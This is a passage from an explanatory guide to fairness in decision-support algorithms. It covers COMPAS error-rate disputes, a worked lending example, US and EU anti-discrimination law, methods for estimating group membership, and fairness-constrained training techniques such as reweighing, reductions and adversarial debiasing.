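|---|---|---|
| Base rate: of all defendants, the share who reoffended | 1,901 of 3,696 = 51% | 966 of 2,454 = 39% |
| False positive rate: of those who did not reoffend, the share rated higher risk | 805 of 1,795 = 45% | 349 of 1,488 = 23% |
| False negative rate: of those who reoffended, the share rated low risk | 532 of 1,901 = 28% | 461 of 966 = 48% |
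| Precision: of those rated higher risk, the share who reoffended | 1,369 of 2,174 = 63% | 505 of 854 = 59% |

A "positive" here is a rating of higher risk, which is bad for the defendant. In lending, the equivalent of a false positive is therefore a creditworthy applicant whom the bank rejects, not a borrower who defaults.

ProPublica concluded from the error rates that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe replied that precision was the right measure and was similar for Black and white defendants. Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp argued in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses* that ProPublica had used faulty statistics and had not shown racial bias. They tested calibration, which COMPAS also satisfied.

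Chouldechova's identity explains how both sides' figures could be correct. With base rates of 51% and 39%, equal precision means that at least one error rate must differ between the groups. To match the false positive rate for White defendants while keeping precision at 59%, COMPAS would have had to rate about 70% of Black reoffenders as low risk, instead of 28%. Differences in defendants' records explain only part of the gap in false positives. Among people who did not reoffend, the odds of a higher-risk rating were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants, and still 1.7 times as high after Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

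*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that a mistake in handling screening dates had raised the overall reoffending rate in ProPublica's data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the precision figures but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Error rates and the distribution of risk

Some researchers object that unequal error rates are poor evidence of unfairness. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) repeats an example in which 90% of professional thieves reoffend and 10% of amateurs do. A tool labels every professional as high risk and every amateur as low risk. In a group of 100 professionals and 10 amateurs, its false positive rate is 53%. In a group of 10 professionals and 100 amateurs, it is 1%. The tool applies the same rule to both groups, and the rates differ only because the groups contain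 different proportions of professionals and amateurs.

If a lender holds one group to a stricter standard, the difference appears among applicants who only just qualify. Error rates also include people far from the cutoff, so they depend on how risk is distributed within each group. Economists call this problem infra-marginality.

The three-score tool applies one standard to everyone, since it recommends all applicants with scores of 80% and none with scores of 40%. Group A's true positive rate is higher because more of its repayers have scores of 80%. To raise group B's rate to 80%, the bank would have to recommend 300 more people from that group, 100 with scores of 40% and 200 with scores of 20%. Of these, 220 would default. The bank would also still refuse people from group A with scores of 40%.

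Corbett-Davies and Goel make this argument in detail, using COMPAS data on violent crime. They suppose that courts detain anyone with at least a 25% risk, which means accepting the detention of four people to prevent one violent crime. Equalising false positive rates with the least overall harm would require a threshold of 17% for White defendants and 31% for Black defendants. Courts would then jail some White defendants with a risk below 25% and release riskier Black defendants, possibly endangering the neighbourhoods where those Black defendants live.

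A false positive rate can improve for bad reasons. In one experiment, deliberately blurring the scores of Black defendants made the rates equal across groups only once those scores were barely better than guessing. Arresting more low-risk people for minor drug offences would also lower the rate, because most would be released and would not commit a violent crime.

One reply is that unequal error rates matter to the people affected, whatever causes them. Chouldechova considers two groups of defendants under a policy that gives longer penalties to people rated high-risk. She shows that, among people who do not reoffend, the gap between the groups' average penalties equals the gap in their false positive rates multiplied by the extra penalty for a high-risk rating. With ProPublica's figures, if a high rating meant ten months in custody and a low one none, Black defendants who would not reoffend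 would spend about two months longer in custody on average than white defendants who would not reoffend.

A different reply is that equalised odds penalises the decision maker for poor predictions and so encourages it to collect better data, as Hardt and colleagues argue. Corbett-Davies and Goel answer that predictions in their data were about equally good for both groups, and the false positive rates still differed. But a group's risk distribution depends partly on which inputs the developer collects. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) proves that, under certain conditions, more accurate classifiers show less infra-marginality. In the lending example, group B has 160 repayers with scores of 40% or 20%, and better information about them could raise their scores without the bank lowering its standard.

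The objection also depends on the assumptions that the recorded outcomes are correct and that mistakes harm everyone equally. Corbett-Davies and Goel acknowledge both limits. They accept, for example, that different thresholds could be justified if detention does more harm to one group.

On balance, the objection is a good reason not to treat every gap in error rates as proof of discrimination. Developers still have reason to measure the gaps, because they can reveal missing inputs or faulty records.

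In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) asked 85 people to judge this kind of disparity. Each participant rated the fairness of imaginary cancer prediction systems for two racial groups. Before rating them, participants usually saw how accurate a separate model was for each group. When those accuracies were equal or unknown, participants preferred a system equally accurate for both groups. When the accuracies differed by 10 points, they gave the highest average rating to a system that kept that difference.

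This supports the objection only modestly. Most participants had some technical background, and the study varied accuracy, not base rates or decisions. Participants also tended to prefer a system with accuracies of 95% and 85% for the two groups to one with 95% for both, which is hard to defend because the second system is worse for neither group. The researchers suggest that participants took the original accuracies as a reference point.

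### A procedure for choosing

A developer can narrow the choice by asking whether the recorded outcome is trustworthy, whom each kind of error harms, whether the decision helps or punishes people, and whether the number of places is fixed.

The developer considers the outcome first because most of the criteria depend on it. According to FBI figures cited by Chouldechova, US police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, so many people who appear not to have reoffended may not have been caught. Kusner and colleagues point out that equal opportunity cannot remedy this if police watch some neighbourhoods more closely. The developer can look for a better outcome, such as arrests for violent crime, which researchers believe are less prone to this bias. If there isn't one, the developer can use demographic parity, which does not need the outcome.

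If the outcome is reliable, the developer can list who is harmed by each kind of mistake. When a bank refuses someone who would have repaid, the applicant bears most of the harm, which favours equal opportunity. When both kinds of mistake harm the people concerned, equalised odds fits better. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives the example of a medical treatment with severe side effects, which helps patients who have the disease and harms those who do not. Its method assigns a value to each combination of decision and outcome, then compares the groups' averages. The method also allows goals other than equality, such as doing the best for the worst-off group.

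The main concern is people whom the tool wrongly flags if a high risk score leads to punishment, but people in need whom it misses if the score leads to help. Chouldechova considers demographic parity suitable for jobs and university places, where equal proportions may be desirable or legally required, but difficult to justify for predicting crime.

If the number of places is fixed, helping more people in one group means helping fewer in another. Suppose the bank can make only 900 loans, the number its tool now recommends. Equalising the true positive rates, at about 69% in each group, would mean making about 514 loans to group A and 386 to group B. The number of borrowers who repay would fall from 720 to about 686. A hospital with a fixed number of nurses faces the same choice, and should estimate the equivalent loss before choosing a criterion.

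Whichever criterion the developer chooses, a decision-support tool also needs calibrated scores. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that uncalibrated scores give a decision maker a reason to treat people with the same score differently based on their group.

In the lending example, a loan is a benefit, and creditworthy applicants bear most of the harm from a wrongful refusal. If the repayment records are sound and the bank can raise more money to lend, equal opportunity is the most suitable criterion, alongside calibrated scores. With a tolerance of 5 percentage points, the current tool fails the equal opportunity criterion because its true positive rates are 20 points apart.

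## What the law requires and what demographic data may be used

Before closing that 20-point gap, the bank needs to know whether the law requires it to, and whether it may use applicants' group membership to do so. The answers depend on the place and the kind of decision. In the United States, federal agencies have been abandoning disparate impact, while courts and many states still apply it. The European Union has set detailed duties for developers but postponed them until at least December 2027.

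### The three steps of a disparate impact claim

The disparate impact doctrine dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). A power company required a high school education or a passing score on an intelligence test for certain jobs. Lower courts had found no intent to discriminate, but the Supreme Court ruled against the company because neither requirement was significantly related to job performance and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants.

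In 1991 Congress wrote the doctrine into Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law on employment discrimination. According to the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion by the Justice Department's legal advisers, a claim has three steps:

1. The applicant shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
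2. The employer shows that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity.
3. If the employer succeeds, the applicant can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with a smaller impact, known as a less discriminatory alternative.

Federal lending rules used the same steps until July 2026. In the lending example, a rejected applicant from group B would point to the selection rates of 60% and 30% and trace the difference to the tool. The bank would answer that the tool predicts repayment, since four out of five people it recommends repay. The applicant would then need to find another model that serves the bank equally well and has a smaller gap in selection rates.

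None of these steps requires equal true positive rates. If the bank raised group B's true positive rate to 80% and kept precision at 80%, it would still select 60% of group A and 40% of group B. Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treat a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact, and 40% is two thirds of 60%. So a tool can meet the equal opportunity criterion and still need a business justification.

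### Lending after the change to Regulation B

An executive order of April 2025 directed federal agencies to remove disparate impact from their guidance, regulation and enforcement. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then rewrote Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. Since 1977 the regulation had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" for credit. The version in effect since 21 July 2026 states that the act does not provide for one, according to *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, an article from the National Consumer Law Center, a consumer advocacy group.

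Lenders still may not treat people differently because of a protected characteristic. Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, a law firm's summary, explains that they also may not use neutral criteria as intentional proxies for one. A bank therefore breaks the law if it scores postcodes to exclude Black applicants, but on the CFPB's reading it does not if it scores them only because they predict repayment, even if the effect on Black applicants is the same.

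The CFPB argues mainly from the text of the credit act, which forbids discrimination "on the basis of" protected characteristics but has no phrase about effects, whereas Title VII covers practices that "otherwise adversely affect" employees. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that discrimination laws cover disparate impact when their text refers to the consequences of actions and that reading fits the law's purpose. NCLC replies that congressional committee reports expressly endorsed the *Griggs* approach for credit, that regulators followed it for 50 years, and that Congress repeatedly amended the act without restricting it. Both the textual argument and the evidence of what Congress intended are serious, and the Supreme Court has never decided whether the credit act covers disparate impact.

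Courts do not have to accept the CFPB's reading, because since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they interpret statutes without deferring to agencies. The National Fair Housing Alliance has sued to have the rule struck down, arguing that it conflicts with the act and that the CFPB did not respond adequately to objections. In its suit, the Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime.

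Whether applicants can bring a disparate impact claim under federal law may now depend on the type of loan. Mortgage applicants still can, because the Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims. The federal housing department proposed repealing its disparate impact regulation in January 2026, but an agency cannot overturn a Supreme Court decision. Applicants for car loans and credit cards may have to rely on state law. The National Consumer Law Center lists California, Illinois, Massachusetts, New Jersey and New York among the states with strong protections. A developer who sells one lending tool nationwide therefore still has reason to test for disparate impact.

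### The opinion on employment

The Office of Legal Counsel's opinion, issued on 9 June 2026, concerns the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII. The office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they allow liability for unequal results without regard to the employer's likely intent. It would limit claims in three ways:

- An employer need only show that a practice is a rational way to serve a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests and background checks count as job-related from the start.
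- The applicant must prove that the specific practice caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
- The applicant must prove that an alternative would have less impact and work equally well, taking cost into account.

The office mainly argues that almost every hiring practice affects some groups more than others, so employers who fear lawsuits will start making decisions by race. Its main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009). New Haven, Connecticut, discarded the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled that this was unlawful discrimination because the city lacked strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate impact case.

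*The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability*, by the women's rights organisation NWLC, argues that the law prohibits unjustified practices, not statistical disparities alone. This is right about the second step of a claim, but it does not fully answer the worry about how employers behave, because proving that a test is justified can be expensive. The EEOC's guidelines list between 19 and 34 essential items of documentation, depending on the type of study.

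But the office's lenient standard for employers is hard to reconcile with the statute. In 1989 the Supreme Court left applicants with the burden of persuading a court that a practice was unjustified. Congress responded in 1991 by requiring employers to demonstrate that their practices are job-related and consistent with business necessity. Treating common tests as job-related from the start relieves employers of much of that burden. The office does have some support in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), in which the Supreme Court read a voting rights law in a similarly narrow way.

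The opinion binds only the EEOC and is neither a court ruling nor legislation, according to the law firm Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. The office also did not analyze age discrimination. An employer is now less likely to face a federal investigation over its screening tool. However, National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026) notes that private lawsuits and state claims continue, and that New York recently wrote disparate impact into its human rights law.

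### Vendor liability in *Mobley v. Workday*

The best-known private lawsuit is *Mobley v. Workday*, which tests whether a company that sells hiring software can be liable for discrimination along with the employers that use it. Federal employment discrimination law applies to employers and their agents, and in July 2024 the court ruled that Workday could count as an agent if employers had handed it part of their traditional role, such as rejecting candidates or moving them forward. Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* (2024) reports the judge's concern that employers could otherwise escape liability by delegating decisions to software. The judge dismissed the intentional discrimination claims but let the disparate impact claims proceed.

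A vendor that leaves the decision to a recruiter cannot safely assume it is protected. The court's reasoning covered software that recommends whom to advance as well as software that rejects people. Seyfarth, another law firm, notes that the court contrasted such software with spreadsheets and email systems, to which employers delegate no responsibility.

At this stage, however, the judge had to assume that the allegations of the plaintiff, Derek Mobley, were true. One was that he applied for a job at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected less than an hour later, which suggests that no person had read the application. The argument for liability would be weaker if the evidence showed that recruiters studied each file and often disagreed with the software.

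Later rulings have mostly favoured the plaintiffs. In May 2025 the court provisionally allowed people aged 40 or over to join a collective age discrimination claim, and more than 15,000 have done so. In June 2026 the judge refused to dismiss claims under California law and a claim that the software uses gaps in employment as a proxy for disability, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

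The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to represent all affected applicants. Workday opposed this in November and asked the court to break up the age collective. The court will hear both requests on 9 March 2027. It has not decided whether the software discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

According to Bot Mutiny, Workday argues that applicants report the same results from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not. This comparison is weak evidence for either side, because most applications fail whatever software an employer uses. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) cites the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday's recruiting system in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. Testing whether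 a feature caused a disparity would require comparing selection rates by group among similar applicants, with the feature on and off.

Workday has run its own tests, but the plaintiffs are not allowed to see the data. A magistrate judge ruled in May 2026 that attorney-client privilege protects the data because Workday's lawyers had curated it, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Privilege makes testing less risky for a vendor, but it also gives the vendor a reason not to publish the results, which buyers need to check a claim that the tool is fair by default.

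### Colorado's move from prevention to disclosure

Colorado passed a law in 2024 requiring developers and users of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. The AI company xAI sued in April 2026, arguing among other things that the law forced it to redesign its product around the state's views on fairness. The US Justice Department moved to join the case, and the state agreed to pause enforcement. In May the governor signed a replacement, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

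| | 2024 law | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No separate duty |
| Developer | Give users information for assessing discrimination risks | Document intended uses, types of training data, known limitations and how to carry out human review |
| Organisation using the tool | Run a risk management programme and assess the system's impact | Tell people about the tool beforehand and explain an adverse outcome within 30 days |
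| Person affected | Explanation, correction of data and appeal | Explanation, correction of data and human review |

Colorado's new law, SB 26-189, covers tools that materially influence decisions in areas such as lending, employment and healthcare, so having a person make the final decision does not exempt a tool. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to override the tool's output. National Law Review's *Colorado's SB 26-189* (2026) reports that fines can reach $20,000 per violation and that only the state's attorney general can pursue them.

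The bank in the lending example could comply with SB 26-189 without changing its tool. It would have to tell a rejected applicant from group B what part the tool played and offer a human review, but it would not have to calculate true positive rates. Individual review can correct an error in one person's file but is unlikely to expose a pattern across 2,000 applicants, because each applicant sees only one result. Ordinary discrimination law still applies, but SB 26-189 adds no duty to look for such patterns.

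### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is more preventive. It classes many tools for hiring, credit scoring, education, public benefits and courts as high-risk. Article 10 requires their developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Developers must also look for biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent and reduce them. These requirements closely match checking recorded outcomes, missing groups and proxies before training. The act does not specify a fairness criterion or a maximum gap, so developers still have to choose them.

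Article 14 requires the developer to design the tool so that the person overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The design must also enable that person to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's advice. Under Article 26, an organisation that uses the tool must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The data duties still apply, so a developer cannot leave biased data uncorrected and rely on a loan officer to catch the mistakes.

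These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

Other EU law applies in the meantime. The ban on indirect discrimination, the EU's counterpart to disparate impact, covers neutral practices that put a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless they are an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. Data protection law also restricts fully automated decisions. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that producing a credit score can itself be such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The restrictions can therefore still apply to a tool when a person nominally makes the final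 decision.

The Digital Omnibus also added Article 4a, which allows developers to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. EU law gives special protection to data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, among other things. Sex and age are not on this list, so developers can process them under the ordinary data protection rules. The earlier version of the permission covered only developers of high-risk systems, and Article 4a extends it to organisations that use them and to other AI systems. The processing must be strictly necessary, and the developer must meet all these conditions:

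- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively.
- Technical measures limit re-use and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the developer documents that access.
- No other organisation receives or can see the data.
- The developer deletes the data after correcting the bias or when the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
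- The developer records why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Article 4a does not oblige anyone to hand over their data, and it gives a developer no way to obtain data it lacks.

### Measuring disparities without group data

A developer cannot calculate a group's selection rate without knowing, at least approximately, who belongs to the group. In *Mobley*, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the data the plaintiffs obtained from Workday did not include it, according to Bot Mutiny. In the US, Regulation B generally forbids lenders to ask about race or sex for loans other than mortgages, except for certain self-tests. Mortgage lenders, however, must collect this information. The 2026 rule did not change these provisions.

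The most direct method is self-report, in which applicants state their own group. It records how people identify themselves and works for characteristics that others may not see, such as disability. Its main weakness is that some people do not answer. Suppose the bank surveys its 2,000 applicants after telling them the result. Everyone in group A replies, but in group B only 240 of the 300 recommended applicants and 280 of the 700 others do. Group B's selection rate then appears to be 240 out of 520, or 46%, when it is really 30%. If the bank asks before the decision, on a form that the loan officer never sees, the result cannot influence who replies. The rate will still be wrong if people who distrust banks are less likely to answer and also have weaker applications.

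A second method infers race or ethnicity from names and addresses. The usual version, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, combines census information on surnames and neighbourhoods. For two groups, the probability that someone belongs to group B is

Pr(B ∣ name, place) = *b* / (*a* + *b*)

where *a* = Pr(A ∣ name) × Pr(place ∣ A) and *b* = Pr(B ∣ name) × Pr(place ∣ B). Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group B, and a neighbourhood is home to 3% of all group B members but only 1% of group A. Then *a* is 0.6 × 0.01 = 0.006 and *b* is 0.4 × 0.03 = 0.012, so the probability is 67%. The formula assumes that, within each group, people's surnames have nothing to do with where they live.

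Wrong guesses can make a disparity look smaller or larger. The table shows what the bank would measure if it mistakenly assigned 100 people from each group to the other.

| Who is in the wrong group | Group A selection rate | Group B selection rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| A random 100 from each group | 57% | 33% | 24 points |
| 100 from group B, of whom 60 have a recommendation, and 100 from group A, of whom 30 do | 63% | 27% | 36 points |

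The last row is realistic because addresses correlate with both group and wealth. Members of group B who live in mostly group A neighbourhoods may be richer than the rest of group B, and the method is likely to misclassify them as group A. The tax audit study by Elzayn and colleagues used this method, which is partly why it reported a range for the disparity rather than a single figure. A developer can estimate the error by comparing the guesses with self-reports from a sample of the same applicants.

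Under the third method, a trusted third party such as a statistics office holds the group data. The bank sends it scores and decisions, and it returns only the rates for each group. The bank never learns any applicant's group, which reduces the risk of misuse. But the third party has to match the two sets of records, and matching may fail more often for people who have recently moved or changed their name. If the bank rejects those people more often, leaving them out biases the rates, as non-response does. The third party may also add random noise so that nobody can work out an individual's data. An error of 10 people changes the rate for a group of 1,000 by one percentage point, but the rate for a group of 50 by 20 points. In the EU, Article 4a's ban on sharing is a reason to send the scores to whoever already holds the group data, rather than send the group data to the bank.

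Where the law allows it, asking people to report their own demographic data before the decision is usually the best choice. Inferred data is good enough to detect a large disparity by race or ethnicity, but not to certify that a gap is below 5 points. It also shouldn't be used in individual decisions, since that would mean treating many people as members of the wrong group.

### Whether a model may use group membership

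Measuring a disparity does not change how the bank treats anyone, so the legal dispute is about what the bank may do next. The riskiest option is to set a different threshold for each group. To equalise true positive rates this way, the bank would have to recommend some people from group B while refusing people from group A with the same score. In US lending this is almost certainly disparate treatment, because the applicant's group determines the result. In employment, the 1991 amendments to Title VII expressly forbid adjusting test scores or using different cut-offs because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin.

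The law is less clear about using group membership during training. A developer can train a model to have similar true positive rates across groups, then leave group membership out of the finished model, so that two applicants with identical inputs get identical scores. Supporters argue that this treats no individual differently because of race. They can also cite *Ricci*, in which the Supreme Court said that employers may consider, before they use a test, how to design it to give everyone a fair opportunity. New Haven had instead discarded the results after candidates took the exam.

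The Office of Legal Counsel takes the opposite view, arguing that even a race-neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance, because members of some other group lose by it. The new Regulation B raises a similar problem for lenders, since it covers neutral criteria used as proxies to intentionally advantage or disadvantage a group. If training gives extra weight to an input only because members of group B tend to have it, a court could regard that input as such a proxy.

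The office accepts the third step of a disparate impact claim, under which an employer is liable for refusing an equally effective practice with a smaller disparity. But an employer that switches practices to avoid that liability does so because of the disparity, which the office's broad statement about motive seems to forbid. The conflict is weaker when the two practices work equally well, because nobody has to give up a better test. Choosing between equally accurate models is therefore easier to defend than accepting a less accurate one to reduce a disparity, although the courts have not settled either question.

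EU law is somewhat more permissive, because it allows positive action to compensate for disadvantage. But in *Kalanke* (1995) the Court of Justice rejected a rule that automatically preferred women over equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Article 4a allows a developer to use sensitive data to correct a model's bias, but it does not authorise a bank to decide loans by ethnic origin.

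The safest changes are those a developer would make for accuracy alone. For example, applying one definition of default at every branch makes the records more accurate, whichever group benefits. The developer should write down the reason for the change when making it, because a court may later ask about it.

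## Applying fairness constraints in data preparation and training

Even with one definition of default at every branch, the bank's tool may have a 20-point gap in true positive rates, because the groups may really repay at different rates. The developer can try to reduce the gap before training, by changing how much each record counts, or during training, by limiting the model's gap. Both approaches need group data for the training records, and in the US both carry the unresolved legal risk of group-aware training.

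Deleting the column that records group membership, such as sex, is simple but often does little to reduce disparities. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2012) reports a test that used US census records to predict who had a high income. The gap between the shares of men and women predicted to have high incomes was 16.5 percentage points when the model used sex and 16.7 when it did not.

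### Reweighing the training data

Kamiran and Calders describe a remedy called reweighing, which gives each record a weight that depends on its group *a* and its outcome *y*:

*w*(*a*, *y*) = P(*a*) P(*y*) / P(*a*, *y*)

P(*a*) is the group's share of all records, P(*y*) is the share of records with that outcome, and P(*a*, *y*) is the share with both. The numerator is the expected share if group and outcome were unrelated, so combinations that are rarer than expected get weights above 1.

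Suppose the bank's training records look like the 2,000 applicants in the lending example. Half belong to each group and half repaid, so the expected share of each combination of group and repayment outcome is 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%.

| Records | Number | Observed share | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A, repaid | 600 | 30% | 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 | 500 |
| Group A, defaulted | 400 | 20% | 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 | 500 |
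| Group B, repaid | 400 | 20% | 0.25/0.20 = 1.25 | 500 |
| Group B, defaulted | 600 | 30% | 0.25/0.30 = 0.83 | 500 |

The weighted repayment rate is now 50% in both groups. The learning algorithm multiplies its error on each record by the record's weight. If an algorithm cannot use weights, the developer can duplicate some records and drop others to match the weights.

Reweighing assumes that the model should learn none of the difference in recorded outcomes between groups. Kamiran and Calders had in mind cases such as an employment agency whose records favour white men for senior posts, or a hospital survey in which one interviewer diagnoses anxiety more readily than the others. The assumption also suits the bank whose two branches defined default differently, but it is wrong for the lending example, where group A actually repays more often.

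If the records are accurate, reweighing moves the scores away from the true repayment rates. For a model that can tell the groups apart, it multiplies the predicted odds of repayment by 0.83/1.25, or two thirds, in group A and by 1.5 in group B.

| True chance of repayment | Score after reweighing, group A | Score after reweighing, group B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 73% | 86% |
| 40% | 31% | 50% |
| 20% | 14% | 27% |

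The scores are no longer calibrated, but at a threshold of 70% the tool recommends the same people as before, so the true positive rates stay at 80% and 60%. Reweighing removes a disparity from the training data without checking the disparity in the recommendations. It takes little computation and is worth trying when the recorded outcomes may be wrong, but it is a poor way to achieve equal opportunity when they are reliable.

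### Training under a constraint

Constrained training starts from the criterion itself. For equal opportunity with a tolerance of *ε*, the problem is to

minimise the share of wrong predictions, subject to |TPR<sub>A</sub> − TPR<sub>B</sub>| ≤ *ε*

Most learning algorithms can minimise error but have no way to accept the second condition. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, get around this by converting the condition into weights and running an ordinary algorithm many times. Their method looks for the best balance in

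error + Σ *λ*<sub>k</sub> × (violation<sub>k</sub> − tolerance<sub>k</sub>)

where each *λ*<sub>k</sub> is a penalty on one constraint. In the lending example it works roughly as follows.

1. Train an ordinary model and compare each group's true positive rate with the overall rate. Overall, the tool recommends 720 of 1,000 repayers, or 72%, so group A is 8 points above and group B is 12 points below.
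2. Put a penalty *λ* on group B's shortfall.
3. Convert the penalty into weights and retrain. Each repayer in group B gets a weight of 1 + 3*λ*, each repayer in group A gets 1 − 2*λ*, and defaulters keep a weight of 1. With *λ* at 0.1, the repayers' weights are 1.3 and 0.8.
4. Measure the rates again. Raise the penalty if the shortfall still exceeds the tolerance and lower it if the shortfall is now smaller than the tolerance.
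5. Repeat until changing the model or the penalties would bring almost no further improvement. Return the whole series of models, and choose one at random for each prediction.

The numbers 3 and 2 come from the share of records in each category. Repayers in group B make up 20% of all records, and repayers in both groups together make up 50%, which gives 1/0.2 − 1/0.5 = 3 and 1/0.5 = 2. The weights keep changing in response to the measured gap, unlike in reweighing.

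The method returns a mixture of models because there may be no single model that meets the constraint. Suppose the constraint allows a gap of at most 5 percentage points between two groups' true positive rates. One model has rates of 80% for group A and 60% for group B, and another has 70% and 80%, so both exceed the limit. Choosing between them with equal probability gives average rates of 75% and 70%, a gap of 5 points, which the constraint allows.

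A mixture is awkward in a decision-support tool because a loan officer who runs the same file twice may get two different recommendations. The bank could store the first result, but two applicants with identical finances could still get different answers. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also offer a grid search, which trains a model for each of many penalty settings and lets the developer choose one of the models. The grid search performed almost as well as the mixture on new data. But with four groups instead of two, it must cover three dimensions for demographic parity and six for equalised odds, which takes too much computation. For a tool with two groups, a single model is usually worth a small loss of accuracy.

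The mixture matched or beat reweighing and two other methods on four datasets, which covered income, reoffending, law exams and occupations and each had between 7,918 and 60,420 records. Reweighing often left a substantial disparity. Most methods reduced disparities with little loss of accuracy, except on the Dutch occupation data, where errors rose the most.

Developers of neural networks can also build the limit into a single training run, as *Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (2025) proposes. This kind of training needs quantities that change smoothly, but the number of people a model recommends changes in jumps, so the method limits a smooth approximation. The developer still has to check the gap in the actual recommendations.

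### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, a second model tries to guess each person's group from the first model's output. Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, call the two models the predictor and the adversary. The predictor's objective is roughly to minimise

*L*<sub>P</sub> − *α* *L*<sub>A</sub>

where *L*<sub>P</sub> is its own prediction error, *L*<sub>A</sub> is the adversary's error, and *α* sets how much the adversary's error counts. For equal opportunity, the adversary trains only on people who repaid. If the scores do not help it to guess their group, repayers in both groups have the same distribution of scores.

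Zhang and colleagues used the method to seek equalised odds in a model that predicts which Americans earn more than $50,000. Overall accuracy fell from 86.0% to 84.5%.

| Rate | Women, before | Women, after | Men, before | Men, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 55.1% | 55.4% | 63.3% | 56.5% |
| False positive rate | 2.5% | 6.5% | 9.2% | 7.0% |

The gap in true positive rates shrank from 8 points to 1, almost entirely because the model missed more high-earning men. A bank with this result would turn away more creditworthy men while recommending almost no additional creditworthy women for loans. The developer should therefore check each group's rate as well as the gap. The method of Agarwal and colleagues could also include a minimum rate for each group as a constraint.

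Adversarial training is unstable as well. In Zhang and colleagues' early attempts, the models often ended up closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They got better results by gradually raising *α* while reducing the step size, but still describe the method as "hard to get right and often touchy". Their proof that it reaches the chosen criterion assumes that training converges and requires mathematical conditions that neural networks rarely meet, so a supplier who uses the method has to rely on testing the finished model.

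### Choosing the tolerance

A smaller tolerance usually means more prediction errors. The bank could keep its recommendations for group A and narrow the gap by recommending more people from group B, starting with those who have the highest scores.

| Gap in true positive rates | Additional people recommended | Of whom would repay | Of whom would default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 points | 0 | 0 | 0 |
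| 10 points | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| 5 points | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| 0 points | 300 | 80 | 220 |

Down to 10 points, the bank accepts one and a half more defaulters for each additional repayer, and below that it accepts four. The bank might reasonably stop at 10 points while it looks for better information about low-scoring applicants. The developer should show the bank the whole curve so the bank can decide how many defaults to accept.

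A developer can draw such a curve for a real tool by training models at several tolerances and comparing them on data kept out of training. Agarwal and colleagues tried values from 0.1 to 10 points. Wilms and Heitz add a way to estimate the best result that any method could achieve with the same inputs. The developer estimates how the chances of repayment are distributed in each group, then calculates the accuracy and the gap for many combinations of group thresholds. On the census income data, an existing constrained training method was less accurate than this estimated best at the same gap. The approach handles only one fairness measure at a time, so it does not cover equalised odds.

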